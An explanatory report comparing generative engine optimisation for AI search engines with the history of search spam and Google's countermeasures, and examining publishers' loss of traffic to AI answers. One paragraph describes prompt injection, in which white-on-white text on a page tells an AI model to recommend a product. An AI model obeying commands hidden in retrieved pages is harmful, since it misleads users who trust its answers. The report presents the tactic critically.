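# Generative engine optimisation and publishers' incentives, compared with the history of search engine optimisation

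## How AI search engines build an answer

Search engine optimisation (SEO), which dates from the 1990s, is the practice of changing web pages, or the links that point to them, so that the pages rank higher in a list of search results. Generative engine optimisation (GEO) has a similar aim for AI search engines, a newer kind of system that searches the web and writes an answer from what it finds. Examples include ChatGPT with search, Perplexity and two features of Google Search: AI Overviews, which are summaries at the top of the results page, and AI Mode, a separate tab for more complicated questions. A publisher, meaning anyone who puts pages on the web for others to find, practises GEO by changing or placing content so that these answers cite it or mention its subject.

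An AI answer cites a page when it links to it, and mentions a brand, person or claim when it names it, with or without a link. An answer can recommend a suitcase by name and link only to a magazine's review of it. It can also cite the manufacturer's page for a fact about fabric and then recommend a rival. A cited page may not support the sentence beside the link, as *From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption* (2026) notes from earlier research on these systems.

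*GEO* (Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues, first released in November 2023) coined the term "generative engine optimisation" and tested nine ways of rewriting a page. The term "answer engine optimisation" (AEO) is older. In early 2018, Search Engine Watch's *The rise of Answer Engine Optimization* described it as a strategy for voice assistants, which read out a single answer instead of showing a page of results. More recently, Reuters Institute's *Journalism, media, and technology trends and predictions 2026* (2026) defines AEO as a way to gain visibility in AI chatbots and similar interfaces, and cross-references GEO and SEO. *How To Master Answer Engine Optimization*, from the consultancy Forrester, treats AEO and GEO as two names for the same thing. Vendors also use "AI SEO" and other terms, and there are no agreed boundaries between them.

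Sources disagree about whether GEO is a new discipline. Aggarwal and colleagues argued that SEO methods do not transfer directly, because a language model does more than match keywords. Google takes nearly the opposite view. In May, Google (2026) announced a guide for website owners that promised to correct "AEO/GEO" misconceptions. In the guide, Google maintains that SEO practices still apply because its AI features rest on its ordinary ranking systems, though this claim covers only Google's own products. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, since an AI search engine runs a conventional search and then adds a writing step.

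### One shopping question, step by step

Google's 2025 product announcement, *Shop with AI Mode*, gives the example of a shopper who wants a travel bag for a trip to Portland, Oregon, in May.

An AI search engine first determines whether to run a search, since a language model can also answer from model memory, which is what it already associates with a subject from its training. OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT Search* explains that ChatGPT searches automatically when a question might benefit from information on the web. AI Overviews appear only where Google's systems rate them a useful addition to the normal results, and according to Google's *AI features and your website* they often do not appear. If no search runs, changes that a publisher made to its site last week cannot affect the answer.

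If a search does run, the model turns the user's question into searches of its own, called sub-queries. Google calls this "query fan-out". For the Portland bag, AI Mode runs several searches at once to find out what makes a bag good for rainy weather and long journeys. Google does not give their wording, but "waterproof carry-on bag" and "Portland weather in May" would be plausible. PPC Land reports that Nick Fox, a senior vice president at Google, has put the number of sub-queries at tens, hundreds or even thousands. ChatGPT can send one or more targeted queries, then may send more specific ones after the first results come back. It may also use stored information about the user. If a vegan in San Francisco asks for restaurants "that I'd like", for example, it may search for good vegan restaurants in San Francisco. Publishers therefore compete in searches that no person typed and that they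 normally never see.

In the next step, retrieval, a search system runs the sub-queries and fetches candidate pages, usually in ranked order. Google uses its own index and ranking systems, while ChatGPT sometimes passes its queries to other search providers. For a page to be considered, Google requires that it be in the index and eligible to appear with a snippet, the short excerpt under a search result. The site must also be included in AI features in Search Console, Google's dashboard for site owners. Google's *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners* describes a switch there that lets owners opt out. OpenAI asks site owners to allow its crawler and warns that there is no way to guarantee top placement.

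The model then reads some of the retrieved material and writes an answer from it, a technique engineers call retrieval-augmented generation, or grounding. In the workflow that Aggarwal and colleagues outlined, which resembled Microsoft's BingChat at the time, one model rewrites the question, a second summarises each source, and a third composes the answer from the summaries. For the Portland trip, AI Mode uses the criteria its searches turned up to suggest waterproof bags with pockets that are easy to reach. A page that never names a product can still affect which bags are recommended if it helps to establish that such pockets matter.

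Last, the system adds citations, in the text or in a panel beside or below it. It leaves many of the retrieved pages uncited. In *Understanding ChatGPT Citations*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that one ChatGPT setting retrieved about 23 pages per answer and cited six or seven. The cited pages include supporting pages that users may not see listed separately.

Martinez (2026), in *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines*, a survey of 45 studies, writes the chance of a citation as a product of three probabilities:

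P(page cited) = P(search runs) × P(page retrieved, if search runs) × P(page cited, if retrieved)

Suppose, for illustration, that the question triggers a search four times in five, that the search retrieves the bag maker's page one time in twenty, and that the model cites the page half the time it is retrieved. The page is then cited in 0.8 × 0.05 × 0.5 of all answers, or 2 per cent. Perfect wording could at most double that figure, while perfect retrieval would multiply it by twenty. A publisher who hears that a technique "raises citations by 40 per cent" therefore needs to know which of the three factors changed.

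### How this differs from a list of links

A conventional results page would give the same shopper a list of links to a manufacturer's shop, a magazine's test and a forum thread, each under its own name. She can notice that the company behind a "best travel bags" page also makes the bag it ranks first, and go to the next link. A publisher can measure its success on such a page simply by the position of its link.

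An AI search engine compares sources before the user sees anything. It combines several of them into one block of text, where some support a whole paragraph and others half a sentence, and does not show the sources it considered but left out. This is why Aggarwal and colleagues replaced rank with measures of how much of the answer rests on a source and how early the source appears. Users can still open the citations and check them, but the Reuters Institute observes that ChatGPT and similar chatbots show the links as a small "citations" button. Any judgement about who wrote a page, and why, is now left mostly to the system.

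Publishers also can no longer track a single position, because AI Mode and AI Overviews may use different models and show different links for the same question. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026) found in a large comparison that the pages behind AI answers differ from those an ordinary search returns.

### Where a publisher can act

The bag maker can start with its own page, stating the weight, price and waterproof rating in plain sentences that a model can easily reuse. These changes affect the writing step, so they help only if retrieval has already returned the page.

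Optimising for retrieval is the part of generative engine optimisation most like traditional SEO. Publishers can make sure that crawlers can reach a page, that it loads properly, and that it answers the sub-queries a model is likely to write. Some publishers produce a separate page for every sub-query they can think of.

A company can also influence AI answers through other people's pages, which matter more now than when its main aim was to bring visitors to its own site. Google acknowledges in its guide that its AI features can show what people say about a product in blogs, videos and forum discussions. The maker might send a sample to a magazine, answer questions in a travel forum under the company's name, or pose there as a happy customer.

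Model memory is harder for publishers to influence. They cannot edit a trained model, and text that spreads across the web today can affect only models trained later. A model may also recognise a product without ever suggesting it. Martinez describes a study by Sharma of 112 start-ups, in which ChatGPT recognised 99.4 per cent of the products when the question named them but mentioned them in only 3.32 per cent of questions about their category. For Perplexity the figures were 94.3 and 8.29 per cent. This is one preprint on two systems, and start-ups are an extreme case because little has been written about them, but the gap is wide enough to treat recognising a product and suggesting it as separate outcomes.

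Finally, a publisher can address the model directly with a hidden instruction, which is text on a page or in a link that tells the model what to say or remember. For instance, white text on a white background might tell it to recommend a particular bag above all others. This is a form of prompt injection, the planting of commands in material that a model is supposed to treat as information. A program that only scores pages does not follow commands in them. But a language model takes in a page's facts and commands as the same stream of text, so, as Martinez points out, a helpful rewrite and an injected command reach it through the same channel.

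### What different publishers want

A newspaper needs people to visit its site, where they see advertisements and may buy a subscription. If a reader gets the substance of an article from an AI answer and doesn't visit the site, the newspaper earns nothing, even if the answer credits it. Some news organisations have signed licensing deals with AI companies, but most of the industry still depends on visits.

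The bag manufacturer, by contrast, earns money when someone buys a bag, and the shopper can do that in any shop once she has the name. A mention may be all it needs, though a link to its own site is welcome. Google's shopping announcement even described a button that would have AI Mode complete the purchase for the shopper.

Affiliate sites review products and take a commission when a reader follows their link to a shop and buys, so they depend on clicks as much as newspapers do. Content farms, which mass-produce cheap pages for advertising or affiliate income, also depend on clicks, but a page that cost almost nothing to make needs very few visits to pay for itself. A political actor may want only to have a claim repeated, and may prefer an answer without a citation, since a link would show readers where the claim came from.

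These differences affect who will invest in GEO. If AI answers reduce clicks, a newspaper has less reason to publish, while the manufacturer has as much reason as before. A larger share of pages could then come from publishers with something to sell or a claim to spread, even if no one breaks any rules.

### White hat and black hat

People in the SEO trade call accepted methods "white hat" and deceptive ones "black hat". According to Big Think's *The Dark Side of Search*, black-hat services are not illegal, but Google regards them as tantamount to cheating and may punish a site for using them. Google calls such methods spam, which its policies define as techniques that deceive users or manipulate its systems into featuring content prominently. The definition now includes attempts to manipulate AI responses. Publishing clear, accurate pages that crawlers can read is an accepted method. Black-hat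 methods include repeating keywords until the text sounds unnatural, hiding text from human visitors, and showing a search engine one page and readers another.

All optimisation aims to influence a ranking, so the definition of spam has to depend on purpose and degree. For example, Google counts buying a link to improve a page's ranking as spam, but accepts the same payment for the same link if its code carries a "sponsored" or "nofollow" tag, which readers never see. For articles that an outside company places on a well-known site, Google's policies list several signs of abuse, but no single sign is necessary or sufficient. Google may apply a manual penalty to such an article in results shown outside the European Economic Area, but not in results shown within it.

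SEO consultants work daily with an ever-shifting line between optimisation and manipulation. The Society for Cultural Anthropology's *Shady Cultures*, an essay on their industry, describes how search companies generally tolerate the work, then penalise a site when they think it has gone too far. Gillespie (2017) examines a non-commercial case, the columnist Dan Savage's campaign to give the surname of the US senator Rick Santorum a new meaning. The new meaning topped Google's results for nearly a decade and dropped abruptly during the 2012 Republican nominations, possibly because of changes to the algorithm. In Gillespie's account, search engines have to separate genuine patterns of participation from tactical imitations of them, which is an implicitly political choice made by private companies with their own commercial interests.

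Martinez proposes four tests for whether an optimisation method is acceptable, regardless of a platform's rules. A method must pass all four. The facts and their qualifications must remain true. Statistics, reviews and references must be verifiable. The page must inform its reader and contain no hidden commands to the model. It must also disclose any commercial intent and treat competitors fairly. Under these tests, a bag maker could publish a real laboratory rating but could not invent one or write its own customer reviews.

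The four tests work well for flagrant cases but less well when the problem is the number of pages. A company that makes travel bags could publish three hundred accurate, properly labelled pages, one for each sub-query a model might write about them, and arguably pass all four tests. Under Google's guide, the same pages count as spam if their main purpose is to manipulate rankings or AI responses.

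## The history of search spam and the search engines' responses

Search engines rank pages by signals, measurable features such as the words on a page or the links that point to it. A signal works only as long as the pages that have it tend to be useful, and high rankings are worth enough money that publishers have always had a reason to fake signals. *Web Spam Taxonomy*, a 2005 survey by Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina, reported that the recent growth of web spam was making search results worse. Over about thirty years, spammers have moved from manipulating words to manipulating links, then to publishing cheap articles, and then to exploiting the reputations of other people's sites. These four cycles overlap, and the older methods are all still in use.

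### Keyword stuffing, hidden text and cloaking

In the mid-1990s engines such as AltaVista ranked pages mainly by their text. A standard formula takes each word *t* in the query, counts how often it occurs on the page (term frequency, TF), multiplies the count by a weight for how rare the word is across all pages (inverse document frequency, IDF), and adds up the results:

score(page) = Σ TF(t) × IDF(t)

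Suppose a shopper searches for "waterproof luggage", and the two words have rarity weights of 3 and 2. A page that uses each word twice scores 2 × 3 + 2 × 2 = 10. A page that uses each word fifty times scores 250. Later formulas reduced the benefit of repetition, but publishers still had full control over the word counts.

Keyword stuffing was the crudest way to exploit this. Besides repeating a phrase, a publisher might add blocks of text listing every city it hoped to rank for. Since such pages put visitors off, many publishers hid the extra words, for instance by setting the font size to zero or positioning the text off the screen. Cloaking went further by sending search engines' crawlers a different page from the one visitors saw. *Detecting Semantic Cloaking on the Web* explains that a site's server could recognise a crawler by its network address or by the name in its request. In an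 example from Google, the crawler receives a page about travel destinations, while human visitors see one about discount drugs.

Search spam gave users results that had nothing to do with their search. In May 1996 the Boston Herald reported that operators of pornographic sites were loading their pages with hundreds of irrelevant terms so that search engines would list them among legitimate sites. The newspaper called this "spamdexing", in the earliest known use of the word.

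Search engines responded by discounting repetition, removing offending sites and ignoring the "keywords" tag, a field in a page's code where publishers could describe their own content. This also hurt publishers who had filled in the tag accurately. Rules against cloaking also affected sites that had good reasons to show crawlers different content from visitors. A newspaper with a paywall may want Google to read an article that visitors must pay for, so Google had to write an exception. Search engines did the most to devalue keyword-stuffed pages by moving to evidence from outside the page.

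### PageRank, link farms and Penguin

Links looked harder to fake than words, because somebody else had to make them. Brin and Page, in *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine*, the 1998 paper that presented Google, treated a link as a kind of recommendation and gave more weight to recommendations from pages that had many of their own. They called the resulting score PageRank. For a page A it is

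PR(A) = (1 − d) + d × [PR(T₁)/C(T₁) + … + PR(Tₙ)/C(Tₙ)]

where T₁ to Tₙ are the pages that link to A, C(T) is the number of links on page T, and d is a damping factor, usually 0.85. Each page thus passes on 85 per cent of its score and divides it equally among the pages it links to. Because every score depends on others, a computer starts from a guess and repeats the calculation until the numbers settle.

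A page without any incoming links gets the minimum score, 1 − 0.85 = 0.15. A spammer can create such pages at almost no cost. Suppose he makes 100 of them, and puts a single link on each to the page he wants to promote. This is a link farm. Each page passes on 0.85 × 0.15, so the target's score is

0.15 + 100 × 0.85 × 0.15 = 12.9

That is 86 times the minimum, because 1 + 0.85 × 100 = 86.

The calculation assumes that the engine indexes all 100 pages and applies the published formula without a spam filter. It also assumes that the farm pages have no incoming links and link only to the target, and that the target has no other incoming links and does not link back. If the target instead links to all 100 farm pages and nowhere else, score circulates inside the farm and the target reaches about 310 times the minimum. PageRank was only one part of Google's ranking, so a score 86 times as high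 did not bring 86 times as many visitors.

A spammer with money could buy links instead of building a link farm. A page with a PageRank of 100 and twenty outgoing links passes 0.85 × 100 ÷ 20 = 4.25 to each page it links to, as much as 33 farm pages. Links from newspapers and universities therefore acquired a market price. People who could not afford them posted links in blog comments for free. In 2005 Google and other search companies introduced the "nofollow" tag, which let site owners mark links that should pass on no credit.

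Search spam became an industry with its own infrastructure. *GEOHunter* (2026) lists studies of link-spam networks, botnets used for SEO, campaigns for counterfeit goods, and private blog networks, which are groups of sites that one operator runs as though they were independent. *Adversarial Web Search* (Castillo and Davison, 2010) surveys the research on stopping search spam in more than a hundred pages, including a chapter on curbing what they called "nepotistic linking".

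The best-known case is that of the department store chain J. C. Penney. In February 2011 David Segal reported in The New York Times that it had for months ranked first in Google for searches such as "dresses", "bedding" and "area rugs". Someone had paid for thousands of links to its site, many of them on pages unrelated to clothes or furniture. The company denied knowing about the links and dismissed its SEO consultants. After the newspaper alerted Google, Google penalised the site manually, and within two hours Penney fell from first place to 71st for "Samsonite carry on luggage". The harm to users was less obvious than with keyword stuffing, since Penney did sell luggage, but paid links misled shoppers who took first place as a sign of quality.

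Google followed with a broader countermeasure on 24 April 2012. Penguin, an algorithm that lowered the rankings of sites with manipulative links, noticeably affected about 3 per cent of English-language searches by Google's estimate. Many small businesses lost rankings along with the professional spammers, because they had hired consultants who bought links for them without explaining the risk. They then had to ask dozens of strangers to remove the links, and from October 2012 they could also send Google a list of links to disregard. Even after a clean-up, a site recovered only when Google next ran Penguin, and almost two years passed between the runs of October 2014 and September 2016.

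Penalties for bad links also meant that a company could in principle harm a competitor by buying bad links to its site. The 2016 version of Penguin reduced this risk because it ran continuously and mostly ignored suspicious links instead of demoting the site that received them. Bought links that Google detected were then a waste of money, but no longer much of a danger to the site. Twelve years after the first Penguin, *Misinformation Resilient Search Rankings with Webgraph-based Interventions* (2024) still described link spam as probably the most common black-hat tactic.

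### Content farms and Panda

Meanwhile, another kind of publisher had found a way to rank highly without buying links. For an unusual question, there might be only a handful of relevant pages on the web, none with many links of its own. A passable article that matched the question's wording could then rank first if it was on a large, well-linked site.

Demand Media, an American company founded in 2006 and best known for the how-to site eHow, produced articles and videos to attract search traffic. Daniel Roth, who profiled the company in Wired in 2009, described software that chose subjects by combining what people searched for, what advertisers would pay to appear beside the answer, and how many pages already competed. Freelancers usually earned about $15 for an article, and the company produced about 4,000 articles and videos a day. If, for illustration, advertising brought in $10 per thousand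 views, a $15 article would recover its writer's fee after 1,500 views, and it could stay online for years. An article that took a specialist two days would have needed far more views to cover the writer's pay.

Most of these pages were written by people, covered the subject in their titles, and hid nothing from visitors. They still served users badly, because they were shallow, often came from writers who knew nothing about the subject, and ranked above better sources. The usual spam tests could not catch this, so Google had to judge quality, which is much harder to measure than repetition or suspicious links.

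Google released its answer, Panda, in the United States on 24 February 2011 and said that it noticeably affected 11.8 per cent of searches. Google engineers Amit Singhal and Matt Cutts explained the method to Wired soon afterwards. Outside testers answered questions about sites, such as whether they would trust a site with their credit card. Engineers then looked for measurable signals that could reproduce the testers' judgements across the web.

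Panda's first release hit several sites that published articles by large numbers of outside writers, including HubPages and Suite101, but largely spared eHow. A second release in April hit eHow too. Its owner, Demand Media, had gone public in January 2011 at a value of about $1.5 billion. Graham Holdings bought the company, by then renamed Leaf Group, for about $323 million in 2021. Panda contributed to the fall in value, but so did the spin-off of the company's domain-name business.

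Good writers on weak sites lost rankings too, because Panda scored each site partly as a whole. HubPages responded by moving its authors to separate subdomains, so that careless authors would no longer hurt the rankings of careful ones. Google's dispute with European publishers a decade later was about the same question of whether a section of a site should rank on its own merits.

### Affiliate reviews and the Bevendorff study

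An affiliate page can earn as much as a page funded by advertising with far fewer readers. If a site earns a 4 per cent commission on a $150 travel bag, one sale brings in $6, as much as 600 page views at an advertising rate of $10 per thousand. This makes "best travel bags" a more attractive subject than how to clean one, and it rewards publishers for pages that look like careful reviews, with long texts and many headings, whether or not anyone has handled the bags.

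Google has long had a policy against "thin affiliation", pages that copy a merchant's product descriptions and add nothing. But by the early 2020s many users were complaining that search results for products were mostly such pages. Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues (2024) tested this complaint in *Is Google Getting Worse?*. They took product categories from two public lists, one of them Google's own, and turned them into 7,392 searches such as "best headphones" and "best anvils". They collected the top twenty results from Bing, DuckDuckGo and Startpage, a privacy service that passes on Google's results. After a first collection in August 2022, they repeated the searches about every two weeks from October 2022 to September 2023, a period in which Google made eleven substantial updates to its ranking. In total they collected 6.6 million results.

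For comparison, the researchers ran the same searches on ChatNoir, a research engine that uses a simple text-matching formula to rank pages from a fixed collection of the 200 million most popular web pages. They counted a page as using affiliate marketing if at least one of its links matched the patterns of one of nine large affiliate networks. They also categorised the most frequent sites by hand.

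| | Google (via Startpage) | Bing | DuckDuckGo | ChatNoir |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result pages with affiliate links | 29% | 42% | 41% | 18% |
| Frequent sites classed as spam | 9% | 23% | 31% | 3% |
| Frequent sites classed as review farms | 16% | 15% | 15% | 10% |
| Frequent sites classed as authentic review sites | 2% | 3% | 5% | 0% |

All three commercial engines returned a higher share of pages with affiliate links than ChatNoir, a research engine, where the share was 18 per cent. Comparing them with the whole underlying web collection, where only 2.35 per cent of pages had affiliate links, would overstate the problem because most web pages are not about products. Part of the gap between the commercial engines and ChatNoir may arise because spammers design pages for Google and Bing, and nobody optimises for a research engine.

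Pages nearer the top of the results had more affiliate links on average. The correlation between position and the average number of links was almost perfect (−0.99), but each average covered very many pages, so the correlation could not predict where an individual page would rank. Higher-ranked pages were also longer, simpler and more repetitive.

Bevendorff and colleagues concluded that search engines and spammers were most likely gaining the advantage in turn, rather than either side steadily winning. Spam sites often vanished from Google's results within two weeks of an update. The number of affiliate links on the most heavily loaded pages fell after Google's updates of September 2022, February 2023 and April 2023, but rose gradually between them. Bing's figure dropped by almost 70 per cent between February and August 2023, but from a much higher level. Over the whole period, affiliate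 spam in Google's results declined somewhat, but vocabulary became less varied in all three engines' results.

The study's findings on the question in its title are therefore mixed, and their scope is narrow. The data cover only English-language product searches and start in 2022, so they cannot be used to compare Google with the Google of 2012. The researchers did not ask users whether the results helped them. They inferred text quality from measures such as the ratio of different words to total words, which tends to fall as a text gets longer, and the higher-ranked pages were longer. Their automatic test for identifying reviews was right 79 per cent of the time. The two people who sorted the sites sometimes disagreed about whether a site was a magazine or a review farm, and in those cases gave it the benefit of the doubt.

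In response, a Google spokesperson told Fortune that the study looked narrowly at product reviews and did not reflect overall search quality, and noted that the study had found Google improving and ahead of its competitors. Both statements are accurate. Confino (2024), in *It’s the worst quality results on Google I’ve seen*, also interviewed Lily Ray, an SEO executive, who thought Google had made matters worse in 2023. A series of updates had moved forum posts and other user-generated content up the rankings so that people could find answers from other people. Spammers then put their links on Reddit, LinkedIn and even Google Docs.

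There seems to be no direct replication of the study. *The enshittification of online search?* (2025) points out that hardly any research has measured search quality over time, and covers only coding advice, where quality is easier to define. The nearest later evidence is *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search* (Robertson, Williams and colleagues, 2025). In October 2023, March 2024 and September 2024, the researchers ran 1.4 million searches that people had shared on social media, and looked up a quality score for each site in the results. Only about a third of the pages found for a search in one round still appeared about five months later. Yet the average score rose only from 0.782 to 0.792, although Google completed three core updates and two spam updates in between.

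This suggests neither a collapse nor a clear improvement. But the searches people share on social media differ from those they use to shop. Scoring whole sites also misses the kind of spam that had become common by then, because a bad page on a respected newspaper's site gets the same score as the rest of the site.

### The March 2024 policies

On 5 March 2024, Google announced a large change to its ranking systems and three new spam policies. Each policy targeted a way to gain reputation or publish many pages with little effort.

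Expired domain abuse means buying an abandoned web address and using its old reputation to rank unrelated material. Google's example is a former medical site that now hosts casino pages. Bevendorff and colleagues found several spam sites whose domains had probably been sold or hijacked.

Google replaced its policy against automatically generated text with one against scaled content abuse, which means producing many pages mainly to manipulate rankings and not to help users. As language models improved, Google could no longer always tell whether a machine had written a page, so it applied the same rule to pages written by people, machines or both. A content farm like Demand Media could now count as spam even if humans wrote every word.

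The third policy, on site reputation abuse, took effect on 5 May. In April Google said that results now contained 45 per cent less low-quality, unoriginal content, exceeding its target of 40 per cent. It did not publish the measurements, and the nearly constant scores in Robertson and colleagues' data show no sign of a change that large, though their method would have missed part of it.

Many independent sites lost most of their visitors after Google's 2023 ranking updates, part of its campaign against unhelpful content. PPC Land, a trade publication that strongly sympathises with these sites, describes a later meeting at which Google staff acknowledged that the updates had unintentionally hurt good sites, but offered neither compensation nor a faster recovery.

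### Rented reputation and the European dispute

Google generally presumes that a new page is about as good as the rest of its site. This helps a newspaper's latest article rank before anyone has linked to it, but it also gives the newspaper a ranking advantage it can sell. In a practice known as "parasite SEO", an outside company pays a well-known site to host its coupons, casino lists or affiliate reviews, which then rank far better than they would on the company's own site. Google's *Defending Search users from “Parasite SEO” spam* gives the example of a dubious payday lender that pays a respected website to publish its content. The ranking system then treats the content as the respected site's own, and readers assume that it is.

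Google's site reputation abuse policy of March 2024 applied to outside material that a site published with "little or no first-party oversight" to exploit its own standing in the rankings. That wording gave publishers a defence, since they could assign an editor to oversee a coupon section. In November 2024 Google removed this defence by declaring that a publisher's involvement did not excuse the practice. Google's *Updating our site reputation abuse policy* (2024) counted freelancers and anyone else not directly employed by the site as third parties, but said that using their work was a violation only if the purpose was to abuse rankings.

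Google enforced its site reputation abuse policy mainly through manual actions, which are penalties its staff impose on a particular site or section. These began in the United States in May 2024. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Expands Site Reputation Abuse Enforcement To Europe* (2025) reported many against European sites in January 2025. In Germany, news websites that had ranked high for coupon codes disappeared from the top results, according to Search Engine Land's *Google sending manual actions for site reputation abuse in Germany*.

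For publishers this was a serious loss of income at a bad time. They argued that sponsored sections, affiliate reviews and commercial partnerships are ordinary sources of revenue for news organisations, and that a manual action could remove one of them from search almost overnight (Stanciuc, 2026, *Google stops demoting EU publishers under its spam policy from Sunday*). The German media company ActMeraki complained to the European Commission in April 2025, and three European associations of newspaper and magazine publishers raised similar objections.

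On 13 November 2025 the European Commission opened an investigation into Google's spam policy under the Digital Markets Act, an EU law that sets special obligations for the largest online platforms. RTÉ's *Google hit with EU investigation into its spam policy* quotes the EU's competition chief, Teresa Ribera, who was concerned that Google did not treat news publishers in a "fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory manner". That phrase comes from the Act, and JURIST's *EU launches probe into Google’s anti-spam policy* (2025) identifies the provisions at issue as Articles 6(5) and 6(12), which cover ranking and access to services such as search engines. A company that breaches the Act can be fined up to 10 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover. Google called the investigation misguided and pointed out that a German court had dismissed a similar claim and found the policy valid, reasonable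 and consistently applied.

Google wanted a page's ranking to reflect whoever produced its content, while publishers felt entitled to lend their name to a partner whose work they were willing to host, as newspapers have long done with advertising supplements. The dispute arose because a single penalty covered both a payday lender's page that no editor had read and a coupon section that the publisher's own staff selected and checked. Google's argument is stronger in the first case, and the publishers' argument is stronger in the second.

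Google offered the Commission changes in May 2026 and published them on 28 August. Under Google's *Update to the Site Reputation Policy* (2026), from 30 August manual actions no longer affected results in the European Economic Area (EEA), which consists of the 27 EU countries plus Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein. Google also lifted earlier manual actions there. Whether a penalty applies depends on the searcher's location, so a coupon page on a Spanish newspaper's site can be penalised for a reader in Mexico but not for one in Madrid.

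Inside the EEA, Google may instead classify the section as separate from the rest of the site. Google then no longer presumes that the section's pages are as good as the newspaper's own. The section gradually loses the main site's advantages and comes to rank independently, so its casino pages compete with other casino pages. Google does not rank the section lower because of the classification itself. Publishers can ask Google to reconsider, and eligible ones can then take the dispute to mediation.

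Google also explained more fully how its reviewers decide. The review is the same everywhere, and only the consequences differ. Reviewers ask whether the section looks like the rest of the site and matches it in quality, whether it is clear who wrote it and who answers for it, and whether identical text appears elsewhere. Google's examples give an idea of where the line runs:

- A publisher and a coupon company run a deals section together. The publisher's site links to it prominently, discloses its commercial character and takes editorial responsibility. Google is unlikely to act.
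- A business publication hosts an unsigned article that links to a marketplace for CBD oil. No menu leads to it, nothing discloses its commercial purpose, and the text duplicates the marketplace's own. Google would probably act, outside the EEA.
- A freelancer writes a news site's new cooking section, with original interviews and clearly marked affiliate links. Google is unlikely to act, even if the freelancer does similar work for other publishers.

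Editorial oversight, which had stopped being a defence in November 2024, is thus once again central to the decision.

The Commission welcomed what it called the "repeal" of the policy, though that word is only partly accurate. The Express Tribune's *Google changes spam policy in EU to avert antitrust fine* (2026), a Reuters report, adds that the Commission will monitor how Google applies the new version. In principle, separating a section removes the borrowed advantage without punishing anyone, which is close to what both sides said they wanted. Whether it works depends on how quickly Google's systems learn to rank the sections independently, and three months is too short to tell.

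### What the cycles share, and how long each countermeasure held

All four cycles illustrate Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people start to aim at it. Word counts, links, matching articles and site reputation were all useful evidence before people could profit from faking them. The countermeasures made imitation harder, but the reward for ranking first remained, so spammers moved to whatever was now easiest to imitate. Bevendorff and colleagues found that magazines were the most common newcomers among the leading sites in their product searches, which they took as a hint that adding a low-quality review section to a respected site was profitable.

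Every countermeasure harmed innocent publishers, and those that relied more on judgement harmed more of them. A search engine can reliably detect white text on a white background, but it has to guess whether a newspaper's review section exists for readers or for Google. The small sites that lost their visitors in 2023 got only a meeting, whereas publishers with lawyers and trade associations obtained an investigation and a new procedure.

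All these forms of search spam also depended on people, because the spammer earned nothing until someone clicked on a result. *GEOHunter* notes that AI search engines add a way for a page to have influence without a person reading it, so low-quality text can benefit its publisher even if every visitor would have recognised it and left.

The countermeasures lasted for very different lengths of time:

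- **Link-based ranking**, from 1998, permanently reduced the value of crude keyword stuffing. Within a few years, however, link farms and link sales had made the new signal unreliable too.
- **Penguin** arrived fourteen years after PageRank. It made bought links riskier from 2012 and less useful from 2016, but did not end the trade.
- **Panda** broke the business model of the large content farms within months, and the effect lasted for about a decade, until language models made articles cheaper than Demand Media's freelancers ever had.
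- **Google's updates against affiliate spam** in 2022 and 2023 removed many individual sites for good, but affiliate pages as a group began to recover within months.
- **Manual actions against rented reputation** still apply outside the EEA. Inside it they lasted about nineteen months, from the wave of January 2025 until Google withdrew them under pressure from the Commission.

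## What publishers earn from search results and from AI answers

### The old exchange

For about two decades, publishers let search engines copy their pages and received visitors in return. A newspaper let Google crawl its site, Google showed a headline and a short excerpt, and some of the people who saw them clicked. The newspaper could then show those people advertisements and persuade a few to subscribe. Google never promised visits by contract, but both sides had reason to continue. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, call the relationship symbiotic because search engines needed a steady supply of good pages as much as publishers needed readers.

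One can write a publisher's income from search engines and AI search engines as

income = visits × value per visit + licensing fees + value of being named

Under the old exchange, nearly all of this income came from visits. AI answers reduce visits when they satisfy readers who would otherwise have clicked. They also let some publishers license their content, and they make being named more valuable to companies such as the bag maker.

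Publishers pay for the servers that respond to bots, many of which have nothing to do with AI. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company that millions of websites use, told Fortune (2026) that bots made 57.5 per cent of web page requests in June. The French security group Thales puts the share at 53 per cent. Neither company sees all web traffic.

### How many clicks an AI summary takes away

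Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) uses the browsing records of 900 American adults who had agreed to install a tracking app. In March 2025 they made 68,879 different Google searches, 18 per cent of which produced an AI summary. When a page had a summary, people clicked on an ordinary result in 8 per cent of visits and on a source cited in the summary in 1 per cent. When it had no summary, they clicked on an ordinary result in 15 per cent of visits. They stopped browsing after 26 per cent of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 16 per cent of visits to pages without one.

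The summaries may not have caused all of this gap. Google showed them for 53 per cent of searches with ten or more words, but for only 8 per cent of searches with one or two. Someone who types the name of a shop wants to visit its website, while someone who asks how many ounces are in a pound may never have meant to click. Pew reran the March searches in April to see which ones produced a summary, so some pages may differ from what people originally saw.

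The same researchers later addressed part of this problem in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026), using a statistical model that accounted for the length and wording of each search and for each person's habits. The odds of a click were still about half as high when a summary was present. They make no causal claim, since people who get a summary may differ from others in ways the model leaves out.

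Agarwal and Sen ran an experiment to settle the causal question. In January and February 2026, 1,065 American users of desktop Chrome installed a browser extension for two weeks and were randomly assigned to three groups. The first group, of 396 users, got ordinary Google results. For the second group, of 374, the extension removed any AI Overview and moved the links up to fill the gap. For the third, of 295, it sent all searches to AI Mode. More than 95 per cent of users in each of the first two groups noticed no change or were unsure.

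When Google had an AI overview to show, people who saw it made 0.38 clicks on outside sites per search, compared with 0.61 for people whose browser extension hid it. The overview therefore reduced clicks on outside sites by 38 per cent, and it raised the share of searches without any outside click from 54 to 72 per cent. The two groups behaved alike on searches for which Google had no overview, as expected if the overview caused the difference. According to PPC Land, a revision in June put the reduction at 39.8 per cent.

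Almost all of the effect came from searches with the overview at the top of the page, where Google put it more than 80% of the time. When it appeared lower down, people clicked on other sites as often as they did without an overview. Google chose the position, so the searches with lower overviews may also have been of a different kind. But overviews probably reduce clicks partly by pushing links down the page, not only by answering the question. People sent to AI Mode clicked far less than either of the other groups, though so many dropped out or bypassed the extension that Agarwal and Sen treat this result as exploratory.

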